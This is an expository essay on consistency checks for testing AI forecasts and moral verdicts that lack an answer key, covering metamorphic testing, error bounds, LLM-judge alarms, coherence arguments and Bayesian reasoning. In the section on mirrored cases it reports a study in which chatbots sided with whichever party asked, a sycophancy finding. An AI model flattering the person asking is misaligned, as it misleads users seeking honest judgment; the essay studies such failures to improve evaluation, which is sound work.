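# Consistency Checks on AI Judgment Where No Answer Key Exists

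## What a consistency check is

A consistency check tests an AI system's answers without requiring the examiner to know the right ones. The examiner asks the system two or more related questions and checks whether its answers relate to each other as the correct answers must. Suppose that before the 2026 football World Cup, an examiner asks a forecasting model how likely Argentina is to win the tournament, and it answers 50%. In a separate conversation, the examiner asks how likely Argentina is to survive the group stage, and the model answers 40%. A team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, so the second probability cannot be lower than the first. The examiner therefore knows before the tournament starts that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but not which one.

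The example, apart from the 40%, comes from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), which sets out a general form of the method for AI. Answers pass the check if they satisfy the relation and fail otherwise.

### Questions without an answer key

Most tests of AI systems compare answers with an answer key. A question is uncheckable if no answer key, later outcome or trusted expert can settle it, which can happen for several reasons.

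A forecast for next month can be checked next month, but a forecast for 2080 can't be checked in time to help anyone who has to decide something now. Examiners can test a model on past events instead. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is difficult when nobody outside the developer knows whether the results were in the training data, and that new kinds of event may have no suitable past cases.

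Other questions are too hard for the examiner to judge. If a chess engine gives White a 70% chance of winning from a particular position, people can't judge whether that estimate is right because the engine plays better than they do, even though they can count how many games it wins.

On some questions, people disagree even when they have the facts. This is partly true of bail decisions, where people differ over what a fair decision would be, but outcomes are also missing, because if a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether that suspect would have reoffended. The problem is worse in philosophy, where few high-level debates have ever been settled, as *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) observes. That project aims to improve how language models reason about such topics, and it identifies the lack of ground truth (the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows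 it) as its main obstacle. Large moral questions about policy combine these problems. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord describe a "double epistemic predicament": we can't predict the long-run consequences of a big change, and even if we knew them all, we might not know whether they were good on balance.

People put such questions to AI systems anyway. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) cites research in which some users rated a language model's moral advice as equal to or more trustworthy than a human adviser's. The advice therefore needs some test, and the alternatives to a consistency check also have gaps. One proposal is to have two AI systems debate in front of a judge, but *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers need a ground truth to find out whether debate leads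 judges to the right answer. Another is to rate the arguments but not the conclusion. People can probably agree on those ratings more easily, but someone who wanted a verdict still has no way to test it.

An examiner needs much less expertise to run a consistency check. For example, a beginner at chess can see that rotating a board without pawns by ninety degrees doesn't change who is winning, provided nobody can still castle. The beginner can then check whether an engine that would beat any human alive evaluates both positions the same way.

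### The scheme

Fluri and colleagues write the method down with two relations, P and Q. Call the questions x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, their unknown correct answers y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, and the model's answers f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ). P is a relation among the questions that a human can verify. Q is a relation among answers. The examiner needs one premise:

If P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then Q(y₁, …, yₙ) holds.

The check is then whether Q also holds for the model's answers, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). If every answer were correct, the answers would equal y₁, …, yₙ and Q would hold. So if Q fails, at least one answer is wrong. In the World Cup case, P is the condition that the event in x₁ cannot happen without the event in x₂, and Q is the condition that the first probability is no larger than the second. A single violation establishes inconsistency, but proving that a model never violates a rule is very hard for most rules.

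The correct answer to whether Argentina will win the World Cup could mean the eventual outcome, written as 1 or 0, or the probability given by a forecaster who allowed properly for the chance that remains. Paleka and colleagues require a consistency relation to hold for both. The World Cup rule meets both conditions. For outcomes, the champion scores 1 for winning the tournament and 1 for getting out of its group, a team that goes out in the groups scores 0 and 0, and a team that loses a later match scores 0 and 1, so the first number is never larger than the second.

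The scheme assumes that a correct answer exists. Fluri and colleagues describe the ground truth as "unknown (but it exists)". This assumption is safe for a question about the sprint record in 2040, but open to dispute for moral verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat correctness in normative judgment as undefined. If they are right, a failed check on a moral question can't show that the answer was false, but it could still show that the verdict depended on something that should have made no difference.

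Software engineers had the same idea in the 1990s. They use the term "test oracle" for a way to determine whether a program's output is correct. For many systems the right output is unknown, ambiguous or impractical to obtain, which the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed running the program again on an altered input and comparing the two outputs. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can confirm by hand that the route is the shortest. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from a to b must equal the shortest distance from b to a, so the tester can swap the two points and run the program again. If the two distances differ,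 the program has a fault.

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes the principle as an input relation (P) that implies an output relation (Q). His simplest example is that changing the sign of a number leaves its square the same. The method appeals to engineers because a tester who has written one such relation can generate millions of test cases without labelling any. Fluri and colleagues describe their work as metamorphic testing applied where humans cannot determine the truth, rather than where doing so is only difficult. In the 1998 report, Chen and colleagues note that an output accepted by Blum's program checker, an earlier device, may still be incorrect, although any output it rejects is definitely incorrect. The same caution applies to the whole method.

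### Four families of check

The simplest check is paraphrase. Fluri and colleagues asked models whether the Cavendish banana's share of global exports would fall below 50% by 2035, then reworded the question and asked again. Q here is equality, so the two probabilities should be the same.

Reframing goes further than rewording. It keeps the facts but changes how the case presents them. The classic example, which Bostrom and Ord retell, is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave to human subjects in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless someone acts. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody; 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would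 die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the certain option, although saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die. A change of verdict that comes only from how a case is presented is called a framing effect.

An examiner can give a language model both versions in separate conversations. This is harder to do with people, because they remember the first version. van Nuenen and Sachdeva did something similar with 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Among other changes, they had a model retell each post in the third person, as a story about "the main person". Two reviewers read 100 of the altered texts and agreed that every one kept the core conflict.

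A third family uses questions with different content whose answers constrain each other by logic or the rules of probability. Paleka and colleagues use ten such rules, including the paraphrase rule. The table shows five of the others, where F(A) is the probability the forecaster gives to A.

| Rule | Questions put to the forecaster | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 |
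| Consequence | A; B, where A implies B | F(A) ≤ F(B) |
| Conjunction | A; B; A and B | F(A and B) is at most the smaller of F(A) and F(B), and at least F(A) + F(B) − 1 |
| Conditional | A; B given A; A and B | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) |
| Expected evidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | F(A) = F(A given B) × F(B) + F(A given not B) × (1 − F(B)) |

Negation failures are easy to see. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to Trump's election and 0.7 to someone else's, the two add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Failures with conditional probabilities can be harder to spot. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning the US presidency, a 60% chance of winning the popular vote, a 90% chance of winning the popular vote if it wins the presidency, and a 60% chance of winning the presidency if it wins the popular vote. Each estimate seems plausible on its own, but together they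 give two different probabilities of winning both, 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 from the first and third estimates and 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 from the second and fourth.

The last family compares cases that mirror each other or that have a clear order. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used the same Reddit forum and gave chatbots each quarrel twice, once from each side. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and then the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out with her coworkers. The reply was "not at fault" both times. Klem and Peters count this as sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. The result also depends on how the user reaches the model. DeepSeek's model found neither side at fault in 82.3% of pairs through the developers' programming interface and in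 43.0% through the consumer app.

In an ordered case, one version is plainly worse than the other, so it should not get a more favorable verdict. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of real suspects and asked whether to grant bail, then made some of the records worse and asked again. Sometimes the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on the worse one, which is a problem whatever the right bail policy is.

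Philosophers have used comparisons of this kind to check human judgment. Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to detect status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Many people think that a safe method of raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether lowering intelligence would be good. Most would say no, which commits them to the view that the present level is a local optimum, a point from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. A quantity that can take a wide range of values usually has few such points, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them. People who reject both changes therefore need to explain why the present level is best, and if they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

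People sometimes have a good reason to object to a change in either direction. Evolution has probably tuned the ratio of heart size to body size, so it is reasonable to oppose both raising and lowering it. Or the cost of switching may outweigh the gain, which could be why the United States keeps its old units of measurement. Bostrom and Ord add a second version of the test to address the cost of switching. In it, a poison in the water supply lowers everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy exactly makes up for the loss. Years later the poison fades, and people will become cleverer than they ever were unless somebody acts. Hardly anyone would want to top up the poison. Yet letting it fade has the same outcome as the enhancement that the same people opposed, which suggests that their objection came from a preference for the status quo. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status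 quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, replies that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they miss one way of meeting the burden of proof.

### Hard checks and soft checks

Failing the negation rule proves more than failing the reversal test. Negation is a hard check because the relation must hold, so every violation contains an error. The reversal test is a soft check. Its relation usually holds, so a violation needs an explanation, but there may be a good one.

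The swapped-parties check looks hard and, I would argue, is soft.

Klem and Peters allowed only two verdicts, at fault or not at fault. A judge who believed that nobody had done anything wrong would have to answer "not at fault" to both sides, and those answers would be coherent. The forum's users had blamed one party in each of these quarrels, which makes it less likely that nobody was at fault, but Klem and Peters warn against treating the forum's verdicts as moral truth.

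Fluri and colleagues mostly use hard checks, accepting that they will find fewer errors so that they can defend each one. But the wording of the questions can turn a hard rule into a soft one. One of their paraphrase sets asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050, and a supposed paraphrase asks about 100 "casualties". Casualties often include the wounded, so a forecaster could give the second question a higher probability without making a mistake. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and concede that they may have missed some unsound ones.

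Terragni reports that his group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests, a software testing method, on three language models and examined 937 of the violations by hand. Around 62% of those were real faults. The rest were false alarms, which can happen when an edit changes the meaning or when two different outputs are both acceptable. A failure on a soft check may therefore not be a fault, and a person has to examine it to find out.

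### The noise floor

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but Klem and Peters note that some variation has remained in evaluations even at a temperature of zero. The noise floor is the rate at which a model's answer changes when exactly the same question is repeated. An examiner has to measure it before interpreting a flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the wording or presentation changes.

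Suppose a model answers "at fault" 90% of the time on a given case and "not at fault" the other 10%. Two identical runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so if the examiner rewords the case and the rewording has no effect, the answer will still flip 18% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs for each version lowers the chance of a spurious flip to about 5%, which is why careful studies repeat their questions.

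Fluri and colleagues ran this control on GPT-3.5-turbo. When they asked each forecasting question in four different phrasings, about 30% of the sets contained answers more than 20 percentage points apart. When they repeated one phrasing four times, word for word, the figure was 6%, so most of the disagreement came from the wording. The control can also show that an apparent effect could be noise. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits to a moral dilemma, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, but their four models' verdicts varied 4% to 13% of the time with no edit at all. Changing the point of view flipped 24.3%, well above that range.

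*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports the floor in a different unit, the average shift in how often models choose an option. Rerunning the baseline moved that average by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, while the influences under study had effects of 12 to 18 points. These effects are well above the floor, but flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so a small shift doesn't mean that individual verdicts were stable.

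How much random variation a check should tolerate depends partly on how the answers will be used. Paleka and colleagues would not reject an election model for giving 48% on one run and 50% on the next. For an event and its negation near even odds, they count a failure only when the two probabilities add up to roughly 110% or more. Fluri and colleagues are stricter about high-stakes uses, where they think it fair to count randomness in the answers as inconsistency in itself. Someone who asks a chatbot for moral advice will often ask only once, and can't know which of its possible answers they got.

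## What logic alone shows when answers clash and when they agree

Suppose a man describes a quarrel to a model and the model blames him, then clears him when somebody retells the same quarrel in the third person. If the case has a right verdict and the retelling kept everything that matters, one answer is right and the other is wrong, but the clash doesn't show which. An examiner who trusts the first wording more because the man chose it himself needs a separate argument for that preference.

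### A floor under the error rate

Over many such pairs, the same reasoning gives a minimum error rate. Take N pairs of equivalent questions, each with two possible verdicts, so that the model gives 2N answers. Suppose its verdicts differ in a share f of the pairs. Each of those fN pairs contains exactly one wrong answer, and each of the other pairs contains either none or two. So there are at least fN errors among the 2N answers:

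average error rate ≥ fN / 2N = f/2

When there are more than two possible verdicts, both answers in a clashing pair may be wrong. This can only raise the error rate, so the lower bound still holds.

In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, retelling a quarrel from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. If each quarrel has a right verdict and every retelling was equivalent to the original, at least one verdict in each changed pair was wrong, so the models were wrong at least 12% of the time across both wordings. They could have been right about every original post and wrong about 24.3% of the retellings, or the other way round.

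The bound is the same whether a flip came from the wording or from chance. The earlier model that answers "at fault" 90% of the time flips on 18% of repeats, so its error rate must be at least 9%. Its actual error rate is 10% if "at fault" is correct and 90% if it is not.

When only two verdicts are possible, the error rate also has a maximum. If both answers are wrong in every agreeing pair, the error rate is f/2 + (1 − f), or 1 − f/2. A model that flips on 20% of pairs has an error rate between 10% and 90%. The range narrows as the model gets less consistent, from 0–100% for a model that never contradicts itself to exactly 50% for one that contradicts itself on every pair. Agreement may still make an answer more likely to be true, but that depends on how the model's errors arise, which logic alone can't show.

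Asking more often doesn't remove this limit. If ten rewordings of a question produce seven answers of "yes" and three of "no", at least three answers are wrong, and seven are wrong if the correct answer is "no". Logic alone gives no reason to favor the majority.

### Grading the judges

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) builds a more general system from this kind of reasoning in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*. The system applies to classifiers, which are people or programs that sort items under a fixed set of labels. An examiner with no answer key sees how often each classifier used each label and works out which combinations of accuracy are still possible.

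His smallest case has ten items and two labels, a and b. Three numbers describe how a classifier did: how many items are really a, how many of those it labelled correctly, and how many of the real b's it labelled correctly. Before anyone looks at its answers, 286 combinations of these numbers are possible. If it answered a four times and b six times, it can't have more than four correct a's or six correct b's, which leaves 210 combinations.

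The remaining numbers also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the key contains seven a's, and the classifier got three a's and one b right. Since it answered b six times and only one of those answers was right, the other five were really a's. That leaves only two a's it could have got right, not three, so this combination is impossible. Applying this condition to every combination leaves 35.

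Anywhere from none to four of the a answers may be right, which gives five possibilities, and anywhere from none to six of the b answers, which gives seven, so there are 5 × 7 = 35 possible combinations. These include a score of zero and a perfect score, so the examiner still knows nothing about the classifier's overall accuracy, even after ruling out 251 other combinations.

A second classifier that disagrees with the first changes that. Suppose it answers a seven times and b three times. The two must have differed on at least three items, so at least three of their 20 answers are wrong. This is the f/2 bound again, with f at 30%.

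Corrada-Emmanuel turns the method into an alarm. The examiner sets a standard, such as every judge being more than 50% right on every label, then goes through every possible make-up of the answer key, meaning how many items have each label. If no make-up would let all the judges meet the standard, the alarm goes off. He tries it on 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark for language models that act as judges. Each judge reads two models' replies, a and b, and either picks the better one or calls a tie. The two judges were GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators, whose votes he combined. With 25 items and three labels, there are 351 possible make-ups.

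He reports that the alarm goes off for any standard above 46%, and a companion paper, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), uses a standard of 50%. The counts don't support either claim, because the table shows an answer key under which both judges would score much higher than these standards.

| | a | b | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the creators | 5 | 10 | 10 |
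| Answers from GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A possible answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Most the creators could have right | 5 of 6 | 10 of 15 | 4 of 4 |
| Most GPT-4 could have right | 4 of 6 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 4 |

With this key, both judges could be at least two-thirds right on every label, and the item-by-item record of their answers also allows this. An alarm set at 50% should therefore have stayed off. An alarm that requires more than two-thirds is sound, because no key can meet that requirement for both judges. The creators gave only ten b answers, so for them to be more than two-thirds right on b, the key can contain at most 14 b's. In the same way, GPT-4's four a answers limit the key to five a's, and its three ties limit it to four ties. These limits allow at most 23 items, but the test has 25.

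Human experts had also voted on these 25 comparisons, so Corrada-Emmanuel could check the judges against them. By the experts' votes, GPT-4 got one of the seven ties right and the creators got one of the four a's right. Each judge was therefore below 50% on at least one label, but nobody could have proved it from the counts.

When the alarm goes off and the arithmetic is right, the examiner can be certain that no answer key would make all the judges good enough. The alarm doesn't identify the bad judge, because different judges fall short under different keys. Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that the test may also have no correct answers, as may be true of moral questions.

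If the alarm stays off, the examiner has learned very little. In one of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples, two judges each answer "a" ten times and "tie" ten times, yet never give the same answer to the same item. Detecting this disagreement requires an alarm that compares their answers item by item, not just their totals. No version of the alarm can detect a mistake that the judges share.

The method also works on people. Human experts agree with each other on about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons, so by the f/2 bound their average error rate is at least 10%, if each comparison has a right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel wants anyone who publishes an answer key based on disagreeing experts to say what the disagreement implies about the experts' accuracy.

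### Forecasts that lose whatever happens

Two probability forecasts clash, much as two verdicts can, when some other pair of forecasts would score better however events turn out. The clash isn't quite the same, because a probability between 0 and 1 is never simply true or false.

One common penalty is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to A and 0.6 to not-A. If A happens, the total penalty is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If A doesn't happen, the two terms swap and the total is still 0.52.

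| Forecast for A and not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The forecaster would have done slightly better with 0.5 and 0.5 whether A turned out true or false, and can know this before the outcome. But a coherent forecast, one that obeys the rules of probability, can do far worse. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1 and pass the negation check, but if A is false, their penalty is three times that of the incoherent pair.

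A little geometry explains both facts. Treat the two probabilities as the coordinates of a point. The truth will turn out to be one of two corners, (1, 0) if A happens and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. The penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the true corner. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both corners. By Pythagoras, the penalty splits into two parts:

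penalty = d²/2 + 2(m − t)²

Here d is the amount by which the sum of the two forecasts differs from 1, m is the probability of A at the nearest coherent point, and t is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. For the pair 0.6 and 0.6, the first part is 0.02 and the second is 0.50. A negation check measures only the first part, which an examiner can calculate without knowing whether A is true and which is never more than 0.5. The second part depends on whether A is true and can be as high as 2.

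Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that the pattern is general. For every incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a lower penalty in every possible outcome. No other set gets a lower penalty than a coherent set in some outcomes without getting a higher one in others. The result holds for every continuous penalty that is proper, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Squared error is proper. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.6 and 0.2425 for saying 0.65. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome isn't proper, because saying 0.65 instead of 0.6 would lower that person's expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

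The theorem also applies to the forecast that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. Changing both numbers to 45% reduces the penalty from 0.61 to 0.605 if Argentina wins the tournament, from 0.61 to 0.505 if it survives the group stage but doesn't win, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it goes out in the group stage.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti began this line of work using squared error, and the philosopher James M. Joyce later used accuracy to defend the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that, in Joyce's account, a degree of belief is better the closer it is to 1 for a truth and to 0 for a falsehood. For someone with incoherent beliefs, some other set of beliefs would therefore have been closer to the truth whatever the truth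 is, which seems a good reason to call the incoherent beliefs irrational. The second half of the theorem limits what passing a consistency check can show. If two coherent forecasters disagree, each does better than the other in some possible outcome, so logic alone can't determine which forecaster is better.

An older argument treats probabilities as betting prices. Suppose the forecaster who gave 0.6 to both A and not-A will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A happens, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. Someone who sells both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, so the forecaster loses 20 cents either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the theorem that prices that break the rules of probability always allow a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently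 proved the converse in 1955, that prices that obey the rules never allow one, at least with a finite number of bets. Paleka and colleagues use the size of the guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is.

Coherence offers only limited protection against losses. The forecaster with 0.9 and 0.1 can't be sold a Dutch book, but will pay 90 cents for the first ticket and lose all of it if A is false, which is more than the 20 cents the incoherent forecaster was guaranteed to lose.

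Philosophers dispute how much a Dutch book proves about rationality. A forecaster can refuse to bet, and reversing both bets would give the incoherent forecaster a sure gain. The rules of probability also require everyone to give logical truths a probability of 1, but someone who has no idea whether a complicated formula is a logical truth might sensibly say 50%. That answer is incoherent, but it may reflect the person's evidence better than certainty would. So a failed check can show that an answer falls short of the ideal without showing that the forecaster reasoned badly.

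### Passing without knowing anything

Some coherent forecasts are worthless. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the paraphrase, negation and expected-evidence checks. By the same arithmetic, the forecaster passes seven of their ten checks. The forecaster fails the conditional rule, for example, because the combined event should get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 but gets 0.5.

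Passing many different checks is probably hard without a consistent model of the world, as Paleka and colleagues expect, but a consistent model can still be wrong. Suppose a forecaster makes up one detailed story about the next 50 years, with no contradictions in it, and gives 100% to everything that happens in the story and 0% to everything else. This forecaster can pass all ten checks, but will get the highest possible penalty on any question where the story is wrong.

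Consistent answers can still be wrong. Suppose a program should double numbers but triples them instead. An examiner who can't multiply could still test whether f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), where f(x) is the program's answer for x, since doubling has that property. Tripling has it too, because 3(x + y) = 3x + 3y. The program therefore passes for every x and y, even though all its answers except the one for zero are wrong. Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014) note in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof* that the functions on the integers with this property are exactly those that multiply by some constant, so the check can't distinguish doubling from multiplying by any other constant.

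Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld worked out what passing their linearity test proves about a program. The test picks x and y at random and checks whether the program's answers for x and y add up to its answer for x + y. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, sets out the theorem for programs that take a string of n bits and return a single bit, with addition done without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. In this setting, a linear function returns 1 if a fixed set of positions in the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The theorem is that if a program passes the test with probability at least 1 − ε, it agrees with some linear function on at least a share 1 − ε of all inputs.

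The proof gives each linear function a score, equal to the share of inputs on which it agrees with the program minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of these scores add up to 1, so the sum of their cubes can't be larger than the highest score. The probability of passing is one half plus half the sum of the cubes. If a program passes with probability 1 − ε, some linear function must therefore score at least 1 − 2ε, which means it agrees with the program on at least 1 − ε of the inputs.

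Each run of the test checks only three of the program's answers, but enough passing runs can show that nearly all of its answers follow a single linear function. They can't show which one, because every linear function passes every time, and there are 1,048,576 of them for strings of 20 bits.

O'Donnell also describes a way to repair a program that is close to linear. The repair finds the value at x by picking a random y and adding the program's answers at y and x + y. With high probability, this recovers the nearby linear function, even at inputs where the program departs from it. But if a program meant to double numbers triples 95% of them and doubles the other 5%, the equivalent repair, which subtracts the answer at y from the answer at x + y, would replace most of the correct answers with triples.

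An examiner needs a fact from outside the linearity test to find out which linear function a program computes. To test whether a program multiplies by a particular number b, Devadas and Rubinfeld use one product they can work out themselves, b × 2ⁿ, which in binary only requires shifting the digits of b. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes the linearity test as a preprocessing step for longer proofs, followed by tests that check whether the function is one of those wanted.

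One known value other than f(0) determines every other value of a linear function on the integers. If the examiner knows that f(1) should be 2, the tripling program fails. Easy moral cases, on which nearly everyone agrees, may provide similar known answers, but nobody has shown that the answer to an easy moral case determines the answer to a hard one.

### The careful author

What philosophers call the preface paradox limits how much a failed check can show, though failures have so far looked far more informative than passes. A historian writes a long book, checks every claim in it and believes each one. In the preface, the historian takes responsibility for the errors that surely remain. The claims in the book and the claim in the preface can't all be true, so the historian's beliefs are inconsistent. Yet the historian seems perfectly reasonable, and most readers would, if anything, trust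 the book more for the admission.

Suppose the book makes 1,000 claims and each has a 99.9% chance of being true. The expected number of errors is one. If the errors are independent, the chance that the book contains at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The author is right to believe each claim and also to expect a mistake somewhere. These beliefs are inconsistent, so at least one must be false, but an author who gave up all 1,000 claims to remove the inconsistency would lose about 999 true beliefs.

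The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case about a lottery. Exactly one of 1,000 tickets will win, and somebody believes of each ticket that it will lose, so those beliefs can't all be true. Suppose a true belief gains one point and a false one loses ten. The believer then scores 999 − 10 = 989 points whichever ticket wins, while someone who suspended judgment about every ticket would score 0. With two beliefs that can't both be true, the best possible score is 1 − 10 = −9, so suspending judgment is always better. Whether an inconsistency is worth removing therefore depends partly on how many beliefs it involves.

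The f/2 bound has the same feature. If a model contradicts itself on one pair in 1,000, its average error rate is at least 0.05%. An examiner who finds a single contradiction after a long search has proved that the model makes mistakes, as every careful author does. The examiner needs to know how often such contradictions occur before concluding that the model is generally unreliable.

Asking for probabilities removes most of the paradox. An author who gives each claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the whole book a 37% chance of being free of errors is coherent.

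## When agreement makes an answer more likely to be true

Logic alone can't show whether passing a consistency check makes an answer more likely to be right. Probability theory can help, but only if the examiner has some idea of how the model behaves when it is wrong.

The tool is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds that an answer is right are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so 70% means odds of 7 to 3. When an answer passes a check:

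odds after the pass = odds before the pass × (chance that a right answer passes ÷ chance that a wrong answer passes)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a model's first verdicts on some class of dilemmas are right 70% of the time. The examiner rewords each dilemma and asks again, and the model repeats its right verdicts 95% of the time. How much a pass should change our confidence in a verdict depends on how often the model repeats its wrong ones.

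| Wrong verdicts that the model repeats | Likelihood ratio of a pass | First verdict right, after a pass | First verdict right, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 71% | 54% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 82% | 19% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 96% | 11% |

In the 90% row, a pass adds one point and a failure takes away 16. Only 6.5% of the dilemmas in that row produce a failure, and the rarer result must have the larger effect because the two effects balance on average.

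When a question's answer can't be checked, nobody can measure how often wrong verdicts are repeated (the left-hand column), because that requires knowing which verdicts are wrong. An examiner who assumes that passing a consistency check supports a verdict is either guessing at that figure or borrowing it from a field where the answers are known.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Mayo (2025) makes a similar demand in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* without relying on Bayes' rule. Data support a hypothesis H only to the extent that H has passed a test that "probably would have found evidence that H is false" if, and only if, it is false. Mayo calls this severity. A claim that passes a severe test is well tested, which Mayo (2019) distinguishes in *Severe Testing* from being highly probable. Bayesians and their opponents can presumably agree on the minimum described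 in *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), that people aren't taking evidence seriously if they would have found a way to make the data fit the hypothesis even if it were false.

How severe a test is depends partly on the claim being tested. Passing the linearity check a thousand times is a severe test of whether a program is close to linear, but not of whether it doubles or triples numbers. Similarly, if a model's verdict on a moral dilemma stays the same across fifty rewordings, that is good evidence that wording doesn't sway the model on that dilemma. It isn't a severe test of whether the verdict is right, because a wrong verdict might well have stayed the same too.

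### Witnesses who agree

Philosophers debated whether agreement among beliefs makes them more likely to be true long before language models existed. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified because they fit together, rather than because they rest on a secure foundation. One difficulty, which Olsson (2002) notes in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, is that a good novel may be more coherent than reality and still not be true. Many coherent novels can also contradict each other.

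The best case for coherence is an example the American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave in 1946, in which several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. His explanation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, is that a false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories, so two would hardly ever tell the same one. Lewis compares such a coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a large lot several times in a row.

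*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a case with ten equally likely suspects, one of them named Smith. Suppose each witness names the real criminal 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, and that two witnesses name Smith.

- Smith is guilty and both name him: 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0090
- Smith is innocent and both name him: 0.9 × (0.7/9) × (0.7/9) = 0.0054

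The probability that he is guilty is 0.0090 / 0.0144, or about 62%. With one witness it would be 30%, and with three it would be 86%, even though each witness is wrong more often than right.

Now suppose the witnesses know nothing and name a suspect at random, so that each names the criminal 10% of the time.

- Smith is guilty and both name him: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001
- Smith is innocent and both name him: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009

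The probability is still 10%, as it was before anyone spoke. It would stay at 10% even if a hundred such witnesses all named Smith, because their agreement would be equally unlikely whether he was guilty or innocent.

Lewis accepted that coherence can only amplify credibility that is already there. Laurence BonJour, then a leading coherentist, disagreed in 1985. He thought that enough agreement among independent witnesses would show that they were telling the truth, even if none of them had any credibility alone. Michael Huemer gave the first argument against him in 1997, and Olsson proved a more general version. Both arguments assume conditional independence, which means that once you know whether a claim is true, one witness's report doesn't help you predict another's. Under that condition, the witnesses' likelihood ratios multiply. A witness with no credibility has a ratio of 1, so the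 combined ratio for any number of such witnesses is also 1, and their agreement doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

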